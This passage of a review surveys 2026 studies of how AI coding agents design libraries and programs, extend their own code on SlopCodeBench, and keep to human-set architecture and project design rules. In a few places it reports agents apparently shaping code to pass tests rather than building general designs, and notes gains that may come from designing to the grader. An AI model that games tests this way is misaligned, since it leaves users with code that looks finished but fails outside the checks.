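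These percentages are uncertain because a single model, from the same family as one of the three user agents, judged each case once, and no person checked a sample of its judgments. The model also reasoned about what a shorter program would have looked like without running one. But the gap between interface problems and missing capabilities is wide enough that moderate errors would not change which is more common.

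### Copies of familiar libraries

On eleven of the 15 tasks, the designers arrived at the same main abstractions as the human-written library. The command-line task shows what that means. The human library, clap, offers two ways to describe a tool's options. In the "builder" style, the programmer chains calls together:

```
Command::new("resize")
    .arg(Arg::new("width")
        .short('w')
        .long("width")
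        .value_parser(value_parser!(u32))
        .required(true))
```

The program then needs further code to fetch the width by name. In the "derive" style, the programmer declares a data type and clap works out the rest:

```
#[derive(Parser)]
struct Resize {
    #[arg(short, long)]
    width: u32,
}
```

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both reproduced the builder style in all six libraries that Orlanski and colleagues compared for each model. Neither reproduced the derive style, which the reference solutions use. The builder style is a respectable design, but it is wordier than the derive style.

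Whether copying counts against the agents depends on the question. A sensible engineer uses a proven structure when one exists, rather than choosing something original for its own sake. The agents' libraries shared only about a fifth of the public names in the human-written ones, so they did not simply recite the originals. They had to write working code offline for a structure they remembered, and two of them did it well enough to beat the original on this benchmark.

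The result doesn't show whether an agent can find a good structure when it has no existing solution to remember. Orlanski and colleagues chose libraries partly for their age, so every task has a famous answer that has been on the public internet for years. Software for a company's billing rules or a laboratory's instruments usually has no such answer. The Haskell results may hint at how agents do on less familiar work, but this is a guess because Haskell differs from the other languages in so many ways.

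The agents that write the programs also know the human-written libraries from training, which further complicates the comparison with those libraries. Orlanski and colleagues studied this in a companion benchmark, LibraryUseBench, which keeps the human-written library fixed and varies the agent that uses it. When GPT-5.6 Luna received only a short instruction to use the library and write little code, it never opened the library's files in 24% of its attempts. In 92% of those attempts, its program still used the library, from memory. The agent skipped the files only with well-known libraries, and did so in 85% of attempts with Beautiful Soup, a popular Python library for reading web pages.

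When agents did search a library, they mostly searched for function names they already expected to find. Between 64% and 87% of their search terms looked like names in code, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task. They could therefore miss features they didn't remember. In one problem with a text-search library, Luna, at low reasoning effort, searched for "stemming", which lets a search for "run" also find "running". It cut the search results off after 100 lines, concluded that the library had no stemming and scored 0. All six attempts at medium or high effort used the built-in feature and scored between 79 and 96.

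This habit gives human-written libraries an advantage over new ones, except those that resemble a library the user agent remembers. The agents' libraries had a different advantage. Their designers had seen two or three of the scored problems for each task, between 12% and 19% of the total, along with a list of the capabilities that mattered, while the people who wrote pandas had to serve everybody. The first advantage would make Opus 5.5's lead more impressive and the second would make it less so. The experiment can't separate the two effects, so a fair reading is that the best agents' libraries were about as useful as the human ones for this set of problems.

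LibraryUseBench also shows that a library's score depends heavily on the agent using it. With the human-written libraries, Opus 5.5 scored 66.9 when it wrote the programs itself, while the three weaker agents scored 46.6 with a more detailed prompt. Raising Luna's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of tests it passed from 51.4% to 84.5%, and the number of a library's files it read from about two to about fifteen.

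### Telling the designer that only agents will use the library

If designers copy libraries that people made for people, different instructions might produce something better suited to agents. Orlanski and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The standard instructions already described coding agents as the main users. The new ones added that no human needed to understand the library and that the agents using it would be graded on how little code they wrote.

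They also required the designer to start by writing ten to fifteen short programs of the kind users would most want to write, calling functions that did not exist yet. The designer then built the library that would make those programs run. Next it gave each task to a fresh helper agent that had seen only the library and its introduction, and it fixed whatever the helper had trouble with. The short programs went into the package as working examples.

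The score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, still just under that of the human-written libraries. Nearly all the gain came from shorter programs. The libraries became less like the human ones, sharing 13.4% of their public names instead of 19.4%, and in the command-line task, single calls that handled a whole job replaced the long chains of calls. The cost of designing a library almost doubled, from $4.51 to $8.24, while the cost of using one stayed about the same.

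The less familiar libraries did not do worse, so familiar names cannot be the main thing that makes a library useful to agents. It is hard to say which part of the new instructions worked, because Orlanski and colleagues tested them only together. The instructions also described the grading, so some of the gain may come from designing libraries to score well on it. They also asked for a library that no human needs to understand, which is strange if a human will have to approve it. Even with the new instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.5 points lower than Opus 5.5 did with the ordinary ones.

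### A C compiler with a textbook design

The same pattern appears at a much larger scale in a compiler that Anthropic's Claude models wrote in early 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes running 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel for two weeks, without internet access or a central agent to coordinate them. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, and if two tried to claim the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000, the agents wrote a compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust. It can compile the Linux kernel for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

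Carlini left most of the design open. He asked for a compiler that depended on no outside code, was compatible with GCC (the standard free compiler) and could support several kinds of processor. He also specified one part of the architecture, the intermediate representation, which is the form a program takes inside the compiler between the source text and the machine code. He wanted it in "static single assignment" form, where each variable receives a value only once, because this makes it easier to improve the code in several separate passes, but he did not say how to build this representation. During the work he assigned one agent to merge duplicated code and another to criticize the structure as an experienced Rust programmer would and then improve it.

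Chris Lattner, who built the Clang compiler for C, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he reports that the first large batch of code already had the classic compiler structure, and that the agents kept the architecture coherent across the subsystems. The design closely resembles LLVM, the compiler framework that Clang uses, down to the names of particular instructions. Lattner compared the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He considered this real progress and did not object to the borrowing, since he had learned from GCC when he built Clang, but he saw nothing new in the design.

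His criticism was that several of the design choices looked as if the agents had made them to pass the tests, where a person would have built a more general abstraction. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite and thought its list of reported bugs supported this. Carlini called the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. He also found that new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked, and late in the project he had to add automatic checks to block such changes. High coupling could explain the frequent breakage, but a program as intricate as a compiler breaks easily even when its design is good.

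A compiler is a favorable subject for AI design because textbooks have taught its division into stages for decades, several excellent compilers are open source, and the tests are abundant and unambiguous. It is also one case, produced with a model that Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones. Still, two very different exercises gave similar results. In both, the agents competently reproduced a known structure, and weaknesses appeared when someone wanted to use the software in a way that the specification or tests had not spelled out.

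### Whole applications built with Cursor

Most software is more like a shop's website or a budgeting app than a compiler, and an agent building it has plenty of conventions to follow but no single existing program to copy. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, to generate ten applications of this sort, including a vocabulary app for phones and a form-building plugin for the website software WordPress. The projects averaged 16,965 lines of code in 114 files, and the researcher who ran Cursor wrote none of the code.

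Kashif and colleagues guided the process closely. In a pilot, they had only described what they wanted and reacted to the output, and the projects either stopped running or contained serious logical errors as they grew. For the main study, Cursor first drafted a list of requirements and a list of features in the order to build them, and the researchers corrected both. Cursor then built one feature at a time, starting with the database and server and moving on to the screens, while a person tested each piece and reported the faults. Two of the researchers checked the finished applications by hand and found that they met 91% of the requirements on average.

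To judge the design, the researchers ran two programs that scan code for known problems. CodeScene reported 1,305 issues in the ten projects' 169,646 lines, or about 8 per thousand lines. SonarQube reported 4,805, of which the researchers rejected 1,612 as false alarms, including a warning about underscores in a WordPress class name, where WordPress itself recommends them. The remaining 3,193 come to about 19 per thousand lines. Duplicated code, overlong functions and overly complex functions were among the most common issues.

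The large totals are hard to judge because Kashif and colleagues did not run the tools on similar applications written by people, which would also have produced long lists of issues. The two tools agreed on only 133 issues, and many of the findings have little to do with design as Parnas meant it. For example, SonarQube flagged 51 conditions for being phrased in the negative. The duplication is stronger evidence of poor design, because a rule that exists in several places has to be changed in all of them. Carlini had a similar problem and needed an agent dedicated to removing duplicate code.

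### Whether stronger models write worse-structured code

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) ran two experiments and argue in *AI-Generated Smells* that design gets worse as models become more capable, with code that is more bloated and more tightly coupled.

In the first, five models from 2024 and 2025 each solved 90 programming-contest problems in Python, and a tool called PyExamine counted code smells in the solutions. The largest model, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, wrote 11 functions that the tool flagged as too long. The 30-billion-parameter version wrote 7, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 5, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote 2 and Llama 3.3 wrote none. Human solutions to the same problems contained one. The tool also flagged the human solutions four times for using global variables, which it never did for the models' solutions.

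These numbers are small, and differences in code length explain part of the pattern. Zhu and colleagues found that the weaker models often failed before writing enough code to trigger a warning, while the stronger ones wrote long attempts at problems they couldn't solve. In a second round, which used a longer prompt with coding standards and a template, the largest model's count rose from 11 to 13. They concluded that prompting does not fix the problem, but the template required the core logic to go inside a single function, which encourages long functions.

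In the second experiment, MetaGPT, a system in which several AI agents play roles such as architect and engineer, built five complete applications in four versions each, with more requirements in each version than in the last. The code was split into files, as the prompt required, but related behavior was often scattered among them, and some classes had far too many responsibilities. Zhu and colleagues call this a "modular mirage". Across the 20 programs, the number of architectural smells rose very closely with the number of lines of code (rank correlation 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

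The correlation between program length and number of code smells does not establish the paper's law that quality falls as volume grows, because it uses total smells rather than smells per line. If every program had ten smells per thousand lines, the correlation would be 1 even though no program was worse than any other. All 20 programs also came from the same model, so the experiment provides no evidence about more capable ones. The scattering of related code is the better finding, because splitting code into more files would not fix it.

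Newer models produced different results on a small Java project. Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026), in *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?*, compared AI-generated programs for the board game Kalah with programs by postgraduate students in a course on maintainable software. They had 93 student projects from 2021, before AI coding tools were common, and 57 from 2024. Three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each attempted the project 90 times with each of three prompts. The researchers kept only programs that passed every test, so that they could compare design separately from correctness.

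The AI programs were smaller than the students', with fewer classes and less total complexity, and those from two of the three models also had fewer smells per line. Zhang and colleagues think the models simplified too much. Kalah has two players and a board with 14 pits, made up of 12 "houses" for seeds in play and a "store" for each player's winnings. Among the 2021 students, 78% wrote a class for houses and 70% wrote one for stores. GPT-5.4 never wrote either, even when the prompt told it to build the design around the concepts in the requirements. With that prompt, the largest class held between 41% and 52% of the code in a typical AI program, compared with 31% in a typical 2021 student project. The figure for the 2024 students was 40%, but nobody knows how many of them used AI.

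Whether this design is worse depends on whether the rules later change. A plain row of 14 numbers is a good way to represent a Kalah board if they don't, and some programmers would prefer it. The students' version has an obvious place to add houses with special powers if somebody later wants them. Zhang and colleagues did not make such a change, so their finding rests on the principle that important concepts should have their own classes.

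The prompt had a large effect on the design. With no design advice, a typical Gemini 3.1 Pro program put everything in one class. A single line asking for a clear object-oriented design raised that to two classes, and a short list of principles raised it to four. For GPT-5.4, the single line produced nearly all the improvement, increasing the number of classes from four to six and cutting smells from 71 to 20 per thousand lines. The list of principles reduced them only to 16. Even with the list, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 207 smells per thousand lines, compared with 48 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it represented fewer of the game's concepts. But with that prompt it passed all the tests on the first attempt in 83 of 90 runs, compared with 4 for the older model.

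## What happens when AI extends its own code

The Kalah study did not establish which designs would have been easy to extend. SlopCodeBench tests this by making each agent extend its own program several times to meet requirements it could not see at the start.

Orlanski and colleagues published the benchmark in March 2026 and later enlarged it to 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages, or "checkpoints", for a total of 196. They wrote the problems by hand because successive changes in a real project mix new features with unrelated edits. The programs include a backup scheduler, a password manager and a digital circuit simulator. Each specification describes only what a user can observe, such as the commands and the output format, and the agent chooses the files, functions and modules. The agent sees a few examples but none of the tests. It starts a new session at every checkpoint,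 so the only record it has of its earlier decisions is the files it left behind.

### The price of an early choice

The code-search tool, which begins with Python and takes on more languages later, shows how one decision can affect later work. The first version reads a list of rules, each of which is either an exact phrase or a regular expression (a formula for a pattern of characters), and prints a record of every match. Suppose an agent finds the files like this:

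```
for path in root.rglob("*.py"):
    search(path, language="python")
```

This passes the tests, and so does a version that keeps the languages in a table:

```
LANGUAGES = {".py": "python"}

for path in root.rglob("*"):
    if path.suffix in LANGUAGES:
        search(path, LANGUAGES[path.suffix])
```

The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, which together use nine file extensions. The agent can handle these by adding nine entries if it has the table, but otherwise it has to find every place that assumes Python, including the code that checks the rules and the code that prints the results.

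The structural search at the third checkpoint requires a different parser for each language. An agent that stores each parser in the table can handle Go, Rust and Java at the fifth checkpoint mostly by adding entries. An agent that instead wrote a branch for each language in, say, five functions would have to add fifteen branches for the three new languages.

An agent that hardwires Python at the start has not necessarily made a mistake. According to the standard prompt, solving the specification "is all you need to do", and many programmers think it wasteful to prepare for changes that may never come. But the second specification shows that the list of languages can grow, while the program is still small enough to restructure easily.

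Agents often failed at that point. Orlanski, who leads the project, traced several programs from an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark. GPT-5.3 Codex started the code-search tool well. Its exact and regular-expression searches returned matches in the same form, so one piece of code could build the output for both. At the third checkpoint, it could have made the structural search return that form too, but it set the shared variable to an empty value and wrote a separate path for structural matches. The SlopCodeBench paper prints a function from the fifth checkpoint with the same structure. It is 117 lines long and contains nearly all of the program's decision points.

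In the backup scheduler task, GPT-5.3 Codex's first design could not represent the problem. Its function returned only yes or no for whether a job was due, but a job can fall due several times in the period the user asks about. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a function that returned a list of times, and it passed 28 of the 32 tests at the first checkpoint, while Codex passed 21. At the third checkpoint, Codex followed the new specification and required every job to specify a destination for its backups. Older schedules had no such field, so the change broke 28 tests from the earlier checkpoints. Opus kept the old schedules working but did not add the required check.

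Early differences between runs may also grow. Orlanski repeated runs on three problems with two older GPT models, and the spread in test pass rates, relative to the average, rose from 12% at the first checkpoint to 31% at the last. Orlanski attributes this to early decisions compounding. But later checkpoints are also harder, which could widen the spread even if the early decisions made no difference.

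### How the benchmark measures structure

SlopCodeBench has two measures of structure. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function f has a "mass", which combines its cyclomatic complexity (CC) with its number of lines, not counting blank lines and comments (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

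Because of the square root, a function that becomes four times as long only doubles its mass, while doubling its complexity at the same length also doubles it. Consider a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Only A has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 96/116, or 0.83. Suppose a programmer splits A into two functions of 32 lines each. If one gets six of A's 11 decision points and the other gets five, their complexities are 7 and 6. No function now exceeds 10, so erosion drops to 0, although the program still has all its branches.

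Whether the split improves the design depends on where the programmer makes it. If A read a file and then calculated a price, a programmer can change the two new functions separately. If the halves have to pass a dozen variables back and forth, a reader still needs to understand both at once, and now has to look in two places. The threshold also distorts the erosion score, since reducing a function's complexity from 11 to 10 removes its entire mass from the numerator. An agent can also lower the score by adding simple functions and leaving the complex one alone.

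Verbosity is the share of lines that are either wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other lines) / (all lines of code)

A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 60 wasteful lines and 30 duplicated ones, with 10 in both groups, its verbosity is 80/200, or 0.40. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page describes the 205 rules used to identify wasteful patterns. One rule flags code that finds the largest of several numbers by hand instead of using Python's built-in function. Many of these rules concern style, so duplication is better evidence about design.

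### Solve rates

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 agents, and none solved any of the 36 problems from the first checkpoint to the last. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints by the strict measure, which requires the program to pass every test for that checkpoint and all earlier ones. A looser measure, the core solve rate, counts only the tests of a checkpoint's main features.

Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark, keeps a leaderboard with newer models. In November 2026 it did not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. These are some of its results:

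| Model | Reasoning effort | Strict solve rate | Core solve rate | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol | medium | 15.3% | 67.9% | 0.79 | $1.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | $7.91 |
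| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | $2.53 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 196 checkpoints by the strict measure, three more than GPT-5.5. That is slow progress compared with other coding benchmarks, but under this measure, one missed edge case at the first checkpoint makes the agent fail every later checkpoint of the problem unless it happens to fix the error. At the last checkpoint of the circuit simulator, Orlanski found that GPT-5.3 Codex passed 554 of 557 tests and Opus 4.6 passed 553, but neither counts as a solution. The agents mostly build working programs with a few errors that they carry forward.

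Erosion has not fallen steadily across model generations. It was 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7, higher than for Opus 4.5. At extra high effort, Opus 5.5 wrote code that was much less eroded than at medium effort, but it cost about four times as much and solved slightly fewer checkpoints. The leaderboard also reports verbosity, which is supposed to combine two shares, but for the newest models the figure is smaller than one of those shares alone. Erosion is therefore the only usable measure of their code's structure.

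### How the code changes from one checkpoint to the next

Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of each program's most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.

Opus 4.7's work on a command-line tool called forge shows how this happens. At the first checkpoint, the tool's main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used a standard Python library to read the options a user typed. By the eighth checkpoint, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own code, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. One short helper function could have replaced all fourteen branches.

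Most of the growth in verbosity came from copying. Duplication rose by 96% over a run, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed. In the circuit simulator, Opus 4.6 wrote four copies of the same sorting routine, according to Orlanski. One was a general helper that it called nine times elsewhere, but it never replaced the three older copies with it. GPT-5.3 Codex copied less, but wrote six almost identical functions for checking output formats when one function with two parameters would have been enough.

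In an interview, Orlanski and colleagues said that agents rarely deleted code unless they had no other choice, and that they rewrote calculations their program already contained. In a manufacturing planner for a video game, the fifth checkpoint needs a calculation from the first, and Opus often wrote it again and got it wrong. Information hiding can't help much if the agent doesn't use the module that hides the decision.

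### The comparison with human code

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether ordinary software decays in the same way by measuring 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at up to 30 points in each one's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
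| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in human projects. Human projects grew more verbose almost as often as the agents' programs did, but by much less per step. Popularity made little difference, since projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars averaged 0.33 for erosion and those with more than 10,000 averaged 0.37.

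This comparison has a serious weakness because the people and the agents wrote different programs. The human projects include scientific libraries and web frameworks, while many of the benchmark's programs are command-line tools, which handle many options and error messages and may naturally collect branches in one place. The sample also consists of projects that people chose to keep maintaining, so it probably leaves out much bad code. Finally, an agent's checkpoint adds a feature, while the gap between two sampled points in a project's history might contain a small fix or years of work.

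Orlanski and colleagues did not ask people to attempt the 36 problems, so the twofold gap could be partly due to the tasks. Erosion also varied widely among the human projects, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so Fable 5.1's 0.47 is above their average but not unusual among them.

### Prompts that ask for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three GPT models. Their "anti-slop" prompt listed things to avoid, such as oversized functions, deep nesting, long if-else chains, and unnecessary error checks. The other contained instructions to plan before coding and to clean up the code after it worked.

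The anti-slop prompt had the larger effect. Averaged over all checkpoints, it cut erosion by 34% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 45% for GPT-5.4 (from 0.51 to 0.28), and 58% for GPT-5.5 (from 0.49 to 0.21). It cut verbosity by 28% to 36%. In their abstract, Orlanski and colleagues describe the improvement as up to a third, which is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion.

The code started out better but still tended to get worse from one checkpoint to the next. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The prompts also seemed to reduce correctness somewhat. The average strict solve rate fell by 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and by 3.6 with the planning prompt, and both raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12%. The drop ranged from nothing for GPT-5.3 Codex with the anti-slop prompt to 6.6 points for GPT-5.5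 with the planning prompt. Since a single failed test can make several checkpoints fail the strict measure, a drop of this size may partly be luck.

### Reports during the work

An agent can easily lose track of a prompt from the start of a session over hours of work. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) instead sent the agent a message after every turn in which it changed code. The message listed each changed function with a complexity above 6, gave its score, and asked the agent to simplify it. A comparison group of runs received the same general advice about readable code but no measurements. The researchers used 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems and four smaller models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3.

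The reports almost eliminated erosion, keeping it at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models. With the advice alone, erosion at the end of a run averaged 0.43 for DeepSeek, 0.53 for GLM and 0.70 for Luna. The advice by itself still lowered erosion by between 0.13 and 0.38 compared with no message. For Haiku, it accounted for nearly all of the reduction, leaving only 0.05 for the reports to remove. Reports about untested lines slightly raised erosion for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, so an agent told only about its tests may neglect structure.

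The agents could have achieved this by splitting functions, as in the example with function A. Chapados and colleagues checked by recalculating erosion as if every function with only one caller were written inside that caller. Only 8% to 18% of the difference remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. This test of design is too strict, because it also undoes sensible splits. Other evidence suggests that the agents did more than move code around. The total number of branches fell by 14% to 21% for the same three models. The researchers also read 20 of the largest reductions, from DeepSeek and GLM runs, and judged that 17 had divided the code into named concepts that could be tested separately.

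### Whether eroded code is harder to extend

Parnas objected to bad structure because it makes later changes expensive, but there is little evidence that erosion has this effect on agents. Across the SlopCodeBench runs, erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.02) and a weak correlation with the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.21 for the pass rate and 0.50 for cost, which fits the older studies that Shepperd reviewed.

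Chapados and colleagues also found no gain in correctness when erosion almost vanished. Agents given complexity reports passed 0.3 percentage points more of the hidden tests than agents given only advice, with a plausible range from 1.2 points fewer to 1.8 points more. They think the benchmark's programs are still too small for structure to matter. That is plausible because a model can read a whole small program at once, but nobody has run the longer experiment needed to test it. The main benefit may instead be lower running costs. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) found that agents used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on cleaner code, with no change in their pass rate.

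*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did find that agents have more trouble with agent-written code than with human code written for the same task. The researchers took tasks from four existing benchmarks of changes to real projects. They removed the bodies of the functions involved, kept the names and arguments, and had an agent rewrite the bodies until the old tests passed. The same model then attempted each original task twice, once starting from its own version of the code and once from the human version.

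Four models from 2025 and early 2026 each tried all four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent solved fewer tasks when it built on its own code. It solved more in three and the same number in one. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. Each model tried each task only once, and the comparison on one benchmark covers just 16 tasks, so a single task changes that result by 6 points. The overall direction is therefore more reliable than any single gap.

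Among tasks where only one of the two attempts succeeded, Patel and colleagues found that neither the complexity nor the length of the first version predicted which one did. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function handles bad input or errors, for example by returning an empty value where the human version raised an error. The odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.8 times as high when the agent had made such a change. However, an AI judge traced the failed test directly to the change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, and most of the failures remain unexplained.

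People had already chosen the functions, their names and their arguments, so the agents in this experiment had little design left to do. The gap comes mainly from how the agents wrote the function bodies, and it could be larger or smaller when an agent also decides how to divide the program.

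## Whether AI keeps to a design that people have set

Many teams make the structural decisions themselves and have an agent write the code within that structure. They might require every database query to go through one module, or forbid two services from calling each other. This approach succeeds only if the agent keeps to the structure and still writes code that works.

### Adding structural requirements one at a time

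Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, tested both conditions together. Each agent had to build the server behind Conduit, a demonstration blogging site where people post articles, comment on them and follow one another. The prompt fixed the web framework and every request the server had to answer, and the same 291 automatic checks graded each result. The researchers then added up to three structural requirements:

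- four layers in separate folders, for handling requests, business logic, data access and data models, where each layer may depend only on the one below it
- a particular database, either PostgreSQL or the simpler SQLite
- a particular object-relational mapper (ORM), which is a library that lets a program treat database rows as ordinary objects

The 80 tasks combined each of eight frameworks with ten sets of requirements. For the more capable pairings of model and agent program, the average share of checks passed was 30 percentage points lower with all three requirements than with none. The table shows the share for five pairings on 16 of the tasks, so each figure covers only four tasks. OpenHands, like mini-SWE-agent, is an open-source program for running agents.

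| Model and agent program | No requirements | Layers | Layers, PostgreSQL | Layers, PostgreSQL, ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, mini-SWE-agent | 87.7% | 66.4% | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, OpenHands | 81.6% | 60.6% | 53.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2, mini-SWE-agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |

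With all three requirements in place, the best pairing passed every check in only 8.3% of its runs. The checks run in a fixed order and later ones depend on earlier ones, so a single broken login can make many of them fail.

The agents' failures to follow structural requirements explain almost none of the fall. A run that broke a requirement scored zero, but when Dente and colleagues removed this penalty, the average fall was still 28 points. At most 0.7% of the runs that passed the tests broke a structural requirement. The agents usually built the layers they had been told to build but got the behavior wrong, most often in the code that reads and writes the database.

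That compliance figure is somewhat inflated because the automatic layer check was lenient. It accepted programs with only three of the four layers, and the only imports it flagged were those that point upward, such as data-access code that imports a request handler. It therefore allowed a handler to skip the business logic and use the database code directly, which also breaks the rule.

The 30-point drop also reflects a harder job, not only the need to follow a design. An agent whose prompt does not mention a database can keep the articles in memory, which is much easier. By comparing pairs of tasks that differ in one requirement, Dente and colleagues estimated that requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points and SQLite by 14.3, while requiring the four layers lowered them by 9.1 and an ORM by 1.5 or less. The 9.1-point drop for layers is the better estimate of the effect of a purely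 structural rule. MiniMax-M2.5's score did not fall when the researchers added the layers, and GPT-5.2 did better once the prompt named an ORM, perhaps because the name made clearer how the code should reach its data. All these models are several generations behind the best current ones, so the drop is probably smaller today.

Dente and colleagues also deleted features such as user comments from five existing layered Conduit servers and asked agents to put them back. GPT-5.2 did best, restoring full behavior in 55% of the 20 tasks. They didn't run the same test on unlayered servers, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty came from the structure.

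### Patches that pass the tests and break the project's rules

Much of an established project's design is recorded only in the comments that reviewers leave on proposed changes. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract design rules from those comments, and people then checked which rules applied to which problems. Their benchmark, SWE-Shield, links 1,787 rules to 495 problems from six open-source projects. Three language models vote on whether each patch (a proposed change to the code) satisfies a rule, violates it, or does nothing that the rule covers.

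In one problem, taken from Django, certain database searches returned the same result more than once. The obvious fix is to call `distinct()`, which removes duplicates. Django's developers accepted that fix from a contributor but reverted it after finding that it misbehaved with PostgreSQL. The problem stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. When Yu and colleagues gave the problem to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent also used `distinct()`, and its fix passed every test.

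Another rule concerns the function that locks a file so that two programs do not write to it at once. The function should treat only `BlockingIOError` as a sign that another program holds the lock. The agent's version caught every `OSError`, a much wider category, so it could treat a disk failure as a locked file. Patel and colleagues found that such changes to how a function handles errors were a warning sign for later work on the same code.

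The agent with Gemini 3 Pro passed the tests on 77% of the problems from SWE-bench Verified. Its patches followed every applicable design rule on 43% of the problems and violated at least one on 36%, and no rule applied to the rest. On the harder problems from SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best design results, following every applicable rule on 50% and violating at least one on 37%.

No agent in the study showed more than a negligible link between passing the tests and meeting the design rules. Sonnet 4.5's patches, for example, met the rules in 53% of the cases where they passed the tests and 48% of the cases where they failed.

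The violation rates are hard to interpret without a human baseline, which Yu and colleagues do not provide. They noticed that some patches the projects had accepted also broke the rules, but they did not count them. The number could be large, since the maintainers in METR's study would have merged only 68% of the accepted solutions. Some rules also come from the review of the change that solved the problem, so an agent could not have read them beforehand. The voting models disagreed with human experts in about a fifth of a sample of judgments. For these reasons, the individual percentages are less reliable than the finding that passing the tests is nearly unrelated to following the design rules.

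Yu and colleagues then showed the agents the relevant rules and asked them to revise their patches. Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37% to 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 40% to 35%. Every model except GPT-5 passed fewer tests after the revision. In one case, the rule required the agent to reuse existing functions for finding a minimum and a maximum. The agent recognized this, but its revised patch still fell back on its own version in some situations. Not knowing the rules therefore accounts for only a small part of the violations.

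### Design documents for a new program

The next question is how a team should write its design down. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had agents build a task manager from an empty folder. The design has a router that receives requests, five services (for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications) and an event bus. Services must never call each other. Instead, a service publishes an event, such as a new comment, to the bus, and any service that needs to react subscribes to that event.

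Canedo wrote this design in five forms with the same content: plain prose, diagrams with numbered rules, a formal description of the requests (OpenAPI), a text-based architecture notation called C4, and TypeScript interfaces with import rules. Each of six models built the program three times from each form, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each of the 90 programs from 1 to 10.

The form made little difference to the strongest model, Sonnet 4.6. Its average scores for the five forms differed by only 0.17 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's differed by 2.42. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weakest models, handled a third of the required requests when it worked from prose and all of them when it worked from TypeScript interfaces, which it could copy almost directly into its code. But Gemini 2.5 Pro got its worst score with the same interfaces. With three programs per combination, the experiment is too small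 to show which form a team should choose.

Canedo also had Sonnet 4.6 build the program three times from the features, with no design. These programs handled every request but scored 5.08 on average, compared with 8.42 for programs built from the prose design. None of the three had an event bus, and each kept its data in one shared store.

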